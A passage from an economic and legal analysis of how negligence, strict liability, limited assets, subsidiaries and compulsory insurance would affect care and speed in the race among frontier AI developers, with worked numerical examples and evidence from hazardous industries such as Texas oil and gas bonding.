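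A duty of due care has little effect if developers face no consequences for breaching it. A victim must show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's worry that causation will be hard to prove for AI, because nobody can follow the path from a missing test through the inner workings of a model to the harmful output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the burden of proof when it would shut out a whole class of deserving victims. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, victims can often get to a jury with fairly weak evidence that they would have heeded a warning.

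In the example, the second developer takes its 6 units only if a careless developer has at least a 49% chance of having to pay for the harm, while the first developer needs only a 12% chance. If the true chance lies between these figures, the first developer takes 6 units and the second takes fewer than 3. If Weil is right about proof, liability will therefore fail as a safety floor first for the developers that find safety most expensive.

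### Care and activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished the level of care, which is how carefully people do something, from the level of activity, which is how much of it they do. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, careful drivers owe those pedestrians nothing, so they ignore the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive, and they will take trips that are worth little to them. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the harm they can expect to cause.

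The same holds for a business, except that the effect comes through prices. If taxi drivers are strictly liable for injured pedestrians, they must add the expected damages to their fares, so people take fewer taxis. If they are liable only for negligence, fares stay low and there are too many taxis on the road, even though they are all driven carefully.

Suppose the care example describes a single release, and each developer also decides how many systems to release in a year. The first release is worth 50 to a developer, the second 40, the third 30, and so on. The first developer pays 6 per release under negligence and makes five releases. Under strict liability it pays 19 per release and makes four. The second developer pays 24 per release under negligence and makes three. Under strict liability it pays 36 and makes two.

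The total expected harm is 114 under negligence and 80 under strict liability. If strict liability had changed only the developers' care and not the number of releases, the total would have been 110. Most of the reduction comes from developers making two fewer releases.

In an AI race, the closest thing to activity is how soon a developer starts training its next system and how much computing power it spends on making that system more capable. Shavell's survey treats the decision to drive as activity and the speed of the car as a matter of care. Skipping a month of tests is a lapse that a court can examine, so it falls under care. Starting the next system this year instead of next year is much closer to deciding to drive. Shavell suggests that courts may leave activity out of the negligence inquiry because they would find it hard to work out the right amount. To judge the pace of AI development,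 a court would have to decide how fast the technology ought to advance.

This is a problem for step 6. Negligence is the form of liability most like a safety floor, but it does the least to discourage speed. Strict liability makes speed more expensive, but it lets each developer choose its own level of care.

Shavell identifies a drawback of strict liability in accidents where victims can also reduce the danger. If drivers pay for all the harm, careful pedestrians will walk too much, so the better rule depends on whether it matters more to limit the injurers' activity or the victims'. When a computer worm escapes from an AI company, the people it harms could have updated their software, but they had no control over how fast the company was developing AI. By this test, strict liability looks like the better rule for an AI race.

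Courts may not agree to impose strict liability on AI developers. They generally reserve it for activities that are uncommon and that remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. Ramakrishnan points out that as more companies learn to build models with dangerous abilities, building them becomes less unusual, which weakens the case for classing it as abnormally dangerous. Without a statute, strict liability might stop discouraging developers from rushing just as more of them joined the race.

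### Can negligence reach the decision to release?

Weil expects courts to ask only about established safety practices, so he thinks negligence does not address the decision to build or release a system in the first place. In an unpublished manuscript from July 2026, which Ramakrishnan quotes, he adds that some failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. In such cases a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, so a negligence claim fails however severe the harm.

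Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong both conceptually and legally. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can count as too much activity, but it is just as natural to call it a lack of care in releasing models. Courts have also accepted that doing something at all can be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket where it creates a substantial risk.

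Judges sometimes refuse to let juries consider such questions, partly out of deference to social norms. Most people accept that a driver may take the scenic route, even though it puts more pedestrians at risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be as tolerant of a company that released a dangerous AI system and then argued that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. He found no case of an AI developer trying this defence against a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

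In one of the suits he cites, the estate of a teenager who killed himself alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed. Whichever side is right, the claim fits easily into negligence law because skipping an evaluation is a specific lapse. A jury could punish this kind of haste without deciding how fast AI should develop.

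Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the victim's case go to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A bolder version would have the jury find for the victim unless the developer could show it had taken reasonable care. He admits this brings negligence closer to strict liability. Easier proof should strengthen the safety floor, since fewer careless developers would escape for lack of evidence. A developer that had taken due care would still not be liable, however fast it was moving.

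Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument about reckless releases. But a rule against releasing a system too dangerous for anyone to use would not cover much of the risk-taking in the race. Most of the time, each developer takes a somewhat larger risk than it would take alone, because it wants to finish a few months sooner. That is more like a driver choosing the scenic route than a club playing cricket on a ground where the game is too dangerous, and by his own account few if any judges would let a jury consider the choice of route. Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm that the extra risk causes.

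Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would make developers pay for harm without regard to the benefits of their models. A developer that releases a good medical adviser early helps many people who never pay it, so a rule that counts only the harm would discourage the release too much. Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and add subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change particular decisions. Even a generously funded developer would stop its model from writing useful code if it had to pay whenever someone misused that code. He doubts that any government could design subsidies precise enough to correct this.

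Weil concedes a further gap, which affects both rules. Suppose Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and a system OpenAI releases too early hurts someone. He finds it implausible that a court would make Meta pay. Strict liability can make a developer pay for harm caused by its own haste, but it doesn't cover harm that results when the developer provokes others to hurry.

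### Speed under a safety standard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M economist Li Gan calculates what happens to a race between AI labs when a rule raises safety but doesn't limit speed. Three identical labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its models more powerful. More capable models are more dangerous. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month and reduces the danger at every later stage, so a slower lab reaches each stage better prepared. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

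Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. In it, racing labs take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, figures Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that these labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, and he sets the strength of competition so that they would choose that 50%.

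A different rule would set the same research share for all three labs, at the level that maximises their combined payoff. Capability research would then fall to 0.06% of computing power, the takeoff period would last 69 months, and the risk would be about 6%. If the rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

The two outcomes differ so much because a racing lab needs about 33 times as much extra safety from a month's delay to make the delay worthwhile. About nine tenths of that required safety gain compensates for the lab's lower chance of winning the prize. Under the common rule, delay doesn't lower any lab's chance because all the labs arrive together.

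Gan then raises the safety share to 25% for every lab, as a strict and perfectly enforced standard might do. The extra safety research makes it worthwhile for the labs to go faster, so they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which uses all their remaining computing power. Gan's formula for arrival dates puts the takeoff period at about 16 months, two months shorter than before. The risk falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%. The model probably exaggerates how far labs would speed up, because its labs lose nothing by abandoning their customers, while real developers need the revenue.

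The model has no liability rule, but one variation comes close to what strict liability is meant to do. In the basic version, each lab counts only a third of the danger its research creates, since the other two labs bear the rest. If each lab counts all of it, capability research falls to 3.1% of computing power and the risk falls to 33%. The same formula gives a takeoff period of about 37 months. In this model, the race slows when developers have to count the harm they cause, but raising their safety spending speeds it up.

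The risk is still far above the 6% under the common rule, because the labs keep competing for the prize. The parallel with liability is also rough, because it assumes a lab could pay for a catastrophe and counts only the labs' losses, not the public's.

Most of the benefit is lost when only one lab holds back. If one lab adopts the 0.06% share and the others remain free to choose, they cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. If the one lab instead limits itself to 5% or 10% of computing power, it achieves 28% or 30% of the reduction from applying the same limit to everyone. This supports the claim that liability should cover every competitor.

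Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, such audits can reduce the risk by raising safety effort, but they don't change the race.

The prize in this model depends only on how many months apart the labs arrive. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, whether the two arrive early or late. A rule that delayed every lab by the same number of months would therefore preserve the ranking and the lead, unlike the equal charge in the lottery model. But an equal charge may not cause an equal delay. The developers with k = 1 and k = 4 took different amounts of care under the same strict liability rule, so they would probably lose different amounts of time.

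These results depend on the scenario. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, racing labs face a 25% risk and labs under a common rule face 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A racing lab then requires about 7 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the common rule would, down from 33 times. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, labs don't choose the 50% research share that Gan assumes, however strong the competition is. AI researchers in the surveys he cites gave median estimates of 5 to 10%, but they weren't asked specifically about a takeoff at full speed, for which he would expect a higher figure.

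## What happens when developers have unequal assets?

In most of the examples of care and speed so far, every developer could pay whatever it owed. But a large enough accident would bankrupt any company, and a startup would go bankrupt after a much smaller accident than Alphabet, Google's parent company, would. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. The same liability rule deters such a developer less, as the earlier example of developers with $10 billion and $2 billion in assets showed.

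### Why a developer ignores harm it could never pay for

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. Owing $100,000 is no worse for this person than owing $30,000, since either debt would take everything. Shavell concludes that people with few assets take too little care and do risky things they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. For example, a power company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

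Shavell also found that the problem is less serious under negligence than under strict liability, a point that he notes Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, had analysed before him. The earlier example of care shows why. Take the developer whose care costs 1 per unit, with money again in millions of dollars. Suppose an accident does harm of 100 and happens with probability 1 / (1 + x), where x is the number of units of care, so the expected harm is the same as before. If the developer's assets A are below 100, the most it can lose is A. Under strict liability it chooses x to minimise

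x + A / (1 + x)

A developer with assets A stops adding care x when A / (1 + x)² equals 1, so x = √A − 1. With assets of 100 it takes 9 units of care, as before, and with assets of 64 it takes 7. Its care starts to fall as soon as its assets drop below the harm.

If the rule is negligence and courts set due care at 9 units, complying costs 9. A developer that doesn't comply pays for its care and, if an accident happens, for the harm up to the value of its assets. Its cheapest choice is again √A − 1 units of care, at a total expected cost of 2√A − 1. It complies as long as 2√A − 1 is at least 9, which means assets of at least 25. Below 25, its care drops from 9 units to less than 4. Negligence keeps developers at full care at lower asset levels than strict liability does, because under negligence the ninth unit of care removes the developer's liability, while under strict liability it only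 makes an accident slightly less likely.

That advantage depends on how courts treat causation. The analysis so far assumes that a careless developer pays for every accident it causes. Suppose courts instead make it pay only for accidents that due care would have prevented. Even a developer that takes the required 9 units of care has an accident one time in ten, so a developer that takes only x units has a 1 / (1 + x) − 1/10 chance of paying. With assets of 64, taking 7 units then costs 7 + 64 × (1/8 − 1/10) = 8.6. Complying costs 9, so the developer takes less than due care.

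| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence, paying for all accidents | Care under negligence, paying only for accidents due care would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 64 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 36 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under the narrower version, negligence loses its advantage over strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2008) show in *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment-Proof Injurers* that negligence can even do worse than strict liability when courts apply this test of causation. Since victims normally have to prove causation, the narrower version is probably closer to what courts do.

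A developer with higher safety costs also stops taking due care at a higher level of assets. If care costs 4 per unit, the 9 units required for due care cost 36, and the cheapest alternative costs 4√A − 4, where A is the developer's assets. Even when it has to pay for all accidents, this developer takes due care only if its assets are at least 100.

These thresholds depend on the size of the harm. Suppose an accident is ten times as harmful and a tenth as likely, so the expected harm is unchanged. A developer with assets of 100 and a care cost of 1 now takes only about 2.2 units of care under strict liability, down from 9. Under the broader version of negligence, it needs assets of 250 to make due care worthwhile. Liability is therefore least able to prevent the rare, enormous accidents that worry people most about AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a similar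 point about large companies, whose limited assets matter only in a catastrophe. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

A limit on assets also distorts which accidents a developer tries to prevent. A developer with assets of 50 would pay in full for an accident that causes harm of 10, but would pay only half the cost of one that causes harm of 100. If it instead had unlimited assets and a 50% chance of escaping payment, it would expect to pay half the cost of each. Economists used to treat limited assets and the chance of escaping payment as the same problem, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. But limited assets give a developer good reason to fix small, common faults while neglecting the dangers that could bankrupt it.

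Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) also examines this assumption. If care costs money, there is a partial remedy, which Trout credits to the economist T. Randolph Beard. A developer close to bankruptcy buys safety partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect, so safety is cheaper for it. The effect is small in the example, where a developer with assets of 25 under strict liability takes 4.1 units of care instead of 4. It would be even smaller for a rare catastrophe, because the developer would almost always have kept the money if it had not spent it on safety.

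### How a poorer follower can overtake

In the lottery contest, a unit of speed cost the leader 1 and the follower 2, and the leader had a 67% chance of winning. Suppose each unit of speed now adds 1.5 percentage points to a developer's chance of causing an accident that does harm of 100. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay for the harm expects to lose 0.015 × 100 = 1.5 for each unit of speed. If both can pay, their costs rise to 2.5 and 3.5, and the leader's chance of winning falls to 3.5 / 6, or 58%, which is still higher than the follower's.

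If the follower has assets of only 20, it expects to lose 0.015 × 20 = 0.3 per unit. Its cost is then 2.3, while the leader's is still 2.5. The leader's chance of winning falls to 2.3 / 4.8, or 48%, which makes the follower the favourite. The follower's cost is lower because its victims would bear most of the harm, not because it has become better at building AI.

The follower moves ahead when the gap between the two charges exceeds the gap between the developers' costs of speed, which is 1 here. That happens when the follower's assets fall below about 33. If a unit of speed added less than 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident, the leader's charge would be below 1, and the follower would stay behind even with no assets.

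The follower's limited assets also make the race more dangerous. With a prize of 90, the two developers would buy 30 units of speed between them without liability and 15 if both could pay. When the follower has only 20, they buy 18.75, so expected harm falls from 45 to 28 instead of 22.5. The follower barely slows down, going from 10 units without liability to 9.8.

These results assume the accident happens before anyone wins. If it happened after the follower collected the prize of 90, the follower would have 110 and could pay in full. It would then have more reason to slow down, so the reversal is most likely for accidents during training, testing or early release.

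### Harm that all, some or none can pay for

The poorer developer may also be the leader. If the leader has assets of 20 and the follower can pay in full, liability raises the leader's chance of winning from 67% to 73%, which helps the company that would compensate its victims less. The table gives the results for several combinations, again assuming that each unit of speed raises the chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points.

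| Harm | Leader's assets | Follower's assets | Leader's charge per unit | Follower's charge per unit | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 48% |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 64% |

When every developer can pay the damages it owes, differences in wealth don't affect the charge. A company with assets of 10,000 and one with assets of 100 both expect to lose 1.5 per unit of speed. All the large developers could probably pay for most everyday harm from AI, such as bad advice that costs a customer some money.

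When only some can pay, an equal rule has its most unequal effects, because the cap lowers only the poorer developer's charge.

The inequality remains even when an accident would bankrupt every developer, because bankruptcy costs each owner a different amount. With harm of 1,000, the leader loses 100 and the follower loses 20, so the leader still has five times as much reason to slow down. Raising the harm from 100 to 1,000 therefore leaves the odds at 48%.

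If developers have the same assets but none can pay in full, the burden is equal but far too light. Two developers with assets of 20 each could each cover only 2% of a harm of 1,000. In the contest, they would cut their combined speed from 30 units to 25, whereas developers that could pay in full would cut theirs to less than 3. The equal burden would preserve the developers' ranking, but the race would be almost as dangerous as without liability.

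### What the real developers could pay

Ramakrishnan's list of the leading frontier developers includes divisions of large, profitable companies, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group, and younger companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its audited accounts, Alphabet had about $96 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2024, and about $325 billion in shareholders' equity (the book value of its assets minus its liabilities). Its stock market value was over $2 trillion. Meta had about $78 billion in cash and marketable securities and $183 billion in equity. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so an AI accident would not necessarily stop the income they could use to pay damages.

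Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. These are the company's own unaudited figures, and they are now a year old. Most published figures for OpenAI's revenue and losses also come from company statements or unnamed sources. In the same month, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement showed that a young developer can pay a very large sum while investors are eager to fund it, but they may be much less eager after a serious accident.

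Whether Anthropic could have paid for a $50 billion accident in 2025 depends on which of these figures counts as its assets. It would have been judgment-proof if only the new cash counted, but its valuation was more than three times the cost of the accident. The valuation is the price of a few new shares applied to all the others, so no one could have collected all of it.

Cash is probably too narrow a measure of a developer's assets, because a company can also borrow, sell shares or give its victims part of the business. The prospect of losing the company's whole value deters its owners, even if the victims would recover much less. But an accident can destroy much of that value by itself. Suppose investors value a developer at 100, and an accident would cut its value to 40 because customers and staff leave. Liability can then take only the remaining 40. The prospect of losing the other 60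 is also a reason for care, and it may matter more to a startup than to a company that has an advertising business to fall back on. Trout adds that a company that wants to survive takes more care as liability makes bankruptcy more likely.

None of these measures amounts to much for a small developer. A small company or university group may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it. If the model helps someone do $1 billion of damage, the developer may have almost nothing to pay with. Meta, a wealthy company, has also published model weights.

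These differences suggest that a large accident could put more pressure on Alphabet and Meta than on OpenAI, Anthropic or the smallest developers. If one of the younger companies is ahead, the rule would tend to help it stay there. If Alphabet is ahead, the rule would help the younger companies catch up.

### Assets that victims cannot reach

Counting the assets of a whole corporate group can also overstate what victims could collect. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, but a shareholder normally loses only what it has invested. If a parent company runs its AI business through a subsidiary, victims may be able to collect only from the subsidiary.

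This gives rich companies a reason to move their AI work into subsidiaries with fewer assets. Suppose the leader has assets of 100 and the follower has 20. If the leader moves its AI work into a subsidiary that also has 20, its charge falls from 1.5 to 0.3 per unit, and its chance of winning rises from 48% to 64%. The two developers again face the same charge, but their combined speed rises from 18.75 units to 25.

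A well-known New York case shows how this can work. *Incorporating Responsibility* (Verstein) describes how a careless taxi driver injured John Walkovszky. The fleet's twenty cabs belonged to ten separate corporations with almost no assets, because the income went to investors as it came in. Walkovszky tried to collect from the main shareholder, but the court ruled against him because the law allows people to set up a corporation precisely to avoid personal liability. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) adds that the court would not set the corporate structure aside merely because the companies had too little money.

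Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell thinks this reduces risk if the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. Those conditions fit a company with an AI division better than an outside investor with a minority stake. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), would make all shareholders pay for such harm in proportion to their holdings. Under that rule, Microsoft's wealth would count towards what OpenAI could pay.

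Debt can also keep assets from accident victims. Che and Spier imagine someone who borrows $300 to buy a taxi licence and expects to earn $200 from it. An accident could cause $1,000 of harm. If the licence is security for the loan, the lender takes it after an accident and the victims get only the $200. If the owner also borrows $200 against the earnings and spends the money, the victims get nothing. An AI developer could keep assets from victims on a larger scale by borrowing against its chips and data centres, and one that rents its computing power from a cloud company doesn't own those assets.

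Secured debt can make a borrower safer, however, if it borrows only what it needs. In the example, precautions cost $18 and cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. An owner with $200 to lose saves $20 on average by taking them, so they are worthwhile. If victims were paid before the lender, the lender would charge about 11% interest to cover its risk. The owner would then have only $167 to lose and would save $16.70, so it would skip the precautions. Che and Spier therefore propose paying lenders before victims up to a limit and repaying any further loans only after victims are paid. A company could still borrow cheaply to buy equipment, but it could not use further loans to avoid liability.

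### Evidence from hazardous industries

The best-known evidence that companies respond to liability in this way comes from Ringleb and Wiggins's *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), which studied dangers that may not cause disease until many years after exposure. A large company could hand work with these dangers to a small one, which might have few assets or no longer exist when workers fell ill. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that shareholders of a dissolved company usually remain liable for only three to five years.

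Using regression analysis, Ringleb and Wiggins found that small American companies formed unusually fast in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, relative to the general trend. Che and Spier summarise the estimate as a 20% increase in the number of small corporations. Ringleb and Wiggins attributed the increase to large companies outsourcing risky work, and in a later book chapter they linked it to new liability rules in the early 1970s.

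Ringleb and Wiggins inferred their explanation from a pattern across industries, because their study did not follow individual companies as they handed over dangerous work. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the study did not count how many of the new firms were subsidiaries and how many were independent. This gap is important for AI because a parent company still controls a subsidiary, while an independent contractor may become a new competitor. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that liability may be a poor way to control hazardous industries, but Hansmann and Kraakman think the result is at least as good a reason to reconsider limited liability.

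Later evidence is mixed. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks, which found that the oil industry as a whole had become more vertically integrated in response to greater liability, with companies doing more of the work themselves. Ringleb and Wiggins would predict the opposite. But Hansmann and Kraakman report that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have contractors carry its crude oil. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies increasingly put their liabilities in subsidiaries with few assets, but James White replied that the data show no such increase, as Schwarcz recounts in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*.

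*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic pollution, compares American states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. It finds that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that pollution had influenced the states' choice of law. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

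Outsourcing is harder in frontier AI than in these industries. Training a leading model takes scarce staff and enormous computing power, so a large developer could not easily hand the work to a tiny independent firm. Setting up a subsidiary would be easier, because the parent could pay the subsidiary's bills month by month and leave little in its accounts. The parent would still have to keep the subsidiary's finances separate, and a court might look harder at the arrangement if the parent had set it up just before releasing a dangerous system.

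## Can compulsory insurance or shared liability make the burden equal?

An insurance mandate legally requires developers to hold liability cover before developing or releasing a system. When a developer has too little money to pay for the harm it causes, victims can collect more because the insurer pays. Whether the mandate also makes developers more careful depends on how insurers set premiums.

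### Premiums that follow the risk

In the earlier care example, an accident does harm of 100 and happens with probability 1 / (1 + x), where x is the developer's care and each unit costs 1. Under strict liability, a developer with assets of 36 took 5 units, and one with assets of 100 or more took 9. Suppose the law now makes both of them buy cover for the full 100. The insurer can see how careful each one is, and it charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is then 100 / (1 + x), and each developer minimises

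x + 100 / (1 + x)

The developer's assets no longer appear in the formula. Both developers take 9 units of care and pay a premium of 10, so each bears a total cost of 19. Without insurance, the poorer developer's expected total cost was only 11, because an accident could take no more than its 36 in assets. As Trout puts it, the premium draws the expected losses forward. A developer has to pay it whether or not an accident happens, so bankruptcy can't limit the bill. The poorer developer would never buy this cover voluntarily, so the law has to require it.

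A flat premium has the opposite effect. If the insurer charges everyone 10 regardless of care, each developer minimises x + 10 by taking no care. The poorer developer drops from 5 units to zero and the richer one from 9. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. Trout's example of a flat charge is the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. He thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

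Real premiums fall somewhere between these two. Suppose half of the premium depends on care and the rest is fixed. Both developers then take about 6 units of care. The burden is equal, but the richer developer takes less care than it did without insurance, and their combined expected harm rises from 26.7 to 28.3. If the law let the richer developer rely on its own assets instead, that developer would go back to 9 units and the combined expected harm would fall to 24.1. When insurers can judge care only roughly, requiring every developer to insure can therefore equalize the burden but increase expected harm.

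Cover also has to be large enough. The earlier developer with $2 billion in assets had no financial reason to keep a $150 million safety programme. The programme cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 5% to 1%. The developer had a 50% chance of having to pay if the harm occurred, so the programme cut its chance of paying by 2 percentage points. If it had to insure the full $10 billion, dropping the programme would raise its premium by $200 million, so it would keep the programme. If it had to insure only $2 billion, victims could collect $4 billion from its insurance and assets together, and dropping the programme would cost it $80 million, less than the programme itself. It would need at least $5.5 billion of cover for the programme to be worth keeping.

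In the contest for a prize, compulsory insurance can remove the advantage of having few assets. The follower had assets of 20 and paid only 0.3 in expected damages per unit of speed, while the leader paid 1.5, which cut the leader's chance of winning to 48%. If the follower must buy full cover at a fair price, it also pays 1.5, and the leader's chance returns to 58%.

Insurers have to charge more than the expected loss, because they must assess each client and hold capital against a bad year. If the leader is rich enough to go without insurance, only the follower pays this extra cost. If premiums are twice the expected loss, the follower pays 3 per unit of speed and the leader's chance is 67%, the same as with no liability. At three times the expected loss, the leader's chance is 72%, so an expensive mandate can leave a rich leader better off than no liability would.

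### Requiring assets instead

A government could instead require AI developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell compared the two approaches in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005). An asset rule doesn't depend on an insurer being able to observe how careful the developer is, because the developer's own money remains at stake.

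In the care example, a developer that must hold assets of 50 takes about 6 units of care, the same as under a mandate where half of the premium depends on care. The richer developer, which already meets the rule, still takes 9. Requiring assets of 100 would bring everyone to 9 units, but the developer with assets of 36 would have to raise another 64 or leave the market. With risk-priced insurance, it could stay by paying a premium of 10.

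Trout notes that theorists disagree about whether asset rules or insurance is better. Asset rules may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be. An AI developer partly controls both. Testing a model before release makes an accident less likely, while limiting how many people can use it reduces the damage.

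Minimum asset requirements favor rich developers, which already meet them. A startup would have to raise money from investors and hold it in reserve while its rivals spent theirs on chips.

### Compulsory cover in Texas

In 2001, Texas began requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a financial guarantee that pays for damage the company can't cover itself. Before that, many small producers could go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up their wells. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the price after looking at a company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

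The rule took effect in March 2002, but producers had to comply only when they renewed their annual licences, in months the state had assigned. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this staggered start to measure the rule's effects by comparing producers that already had bonds with similar ones whose renewal was still a few months away.

The table gives the share of producers that left the industry each year, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Each year starts in March, and the rule took effect during the 2002 year.

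| Producers, by size | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule drove out small producers and had almost no effect on the largest. The smallest fifth of producers had annual revenue of less than about $27,000, while the largest fifth had more than $1 million. The producers with the worst environmental records were among those that left.

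Among the producers that stayed in business, the smallest four fifths cut output by about 5% once they had bonds. Almost 16% of the drilling leases held by the smallest three fifths also changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with about 9% in a normal year. Most of the lost production went to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its environmental damage may have been greater than its value.

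Safety improved a good deal after the rule. The number of unplugged wells abandoned each month by producers leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by about 69%. The blowout figure is less certain because Boomhower had to use statewide totals, as the records were hard to match to individual companies. Using Louisiana, which had not changed its law, as a comparison, he found a fall of 51%.

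The Texas rule did what its supporters wanted, and it also drove some companies out of the market. Some of them had probably been profitable only because someone else would pay for their accidents, so their exit is hardly a failure of the policy. But premiums also include insurers' own costs, which can exclude careful small companies that would have made a profit at a fair price.

The ranking at the top of the Texas industry didn't change much, because the companies with few assets were also the smallest producers. In frontier AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders but have no parent company with other profitable businesses. A similar rule could therefore put pressure on leading companies, and an established company such as Alphabet might gain on them.

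Later events in Texas show why the amount of cover matters. The state sets a company's bond by its number of wells, and the bond for 100 wells or more is $250,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Plugging one well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), so a company with 100 wells would need at least $2 million to plug them all. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) put the state's backlog of abandoned wells at more than 11,000, a record.

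Large companies can also sell their old wells. The NBER summary describes research by Boomhower and two co-authors on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged after five years than wells that had not. When a large company sold to a small one, the difference was about 9 points. The researchers consider whether small companies can run old wells more cheaply and whether large companies are selling their clean-up bills to buyers that will never pay them, and both may be true.

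### When insurers make their clients safer

Trout asks when the safety work that insurers do outweighs the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers can inspect their clients, make them pay part of each loss, refuse to cover them or require certain precautions. Many cyber insurers, for example, won't cover a company unless its staff use more than a password to log in.

In his view, insurers can do most about rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, which gives companies a reason to protect them even without insurance, but outsiders have no such influence.

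The insurer must also profit from making its clients safer. If one insurer pays for safety research, a competitor can offer lower premiums to the same clients once they are less risky. Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer to a competitive market. The best results have mostly come from mutuals, insurers owned by the companies they cover. American Nuclear Insurers isn't a mutual, but it specialises in nuclear power. Its engineers inspect the plants, and it adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find.

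Clear and strict liability also helps, because under negligence an insurer can save money by helping clients defend themselves in court. An insurer that covers the whole industry may even prefer weak safety standards, since courts compare each company with the rest.

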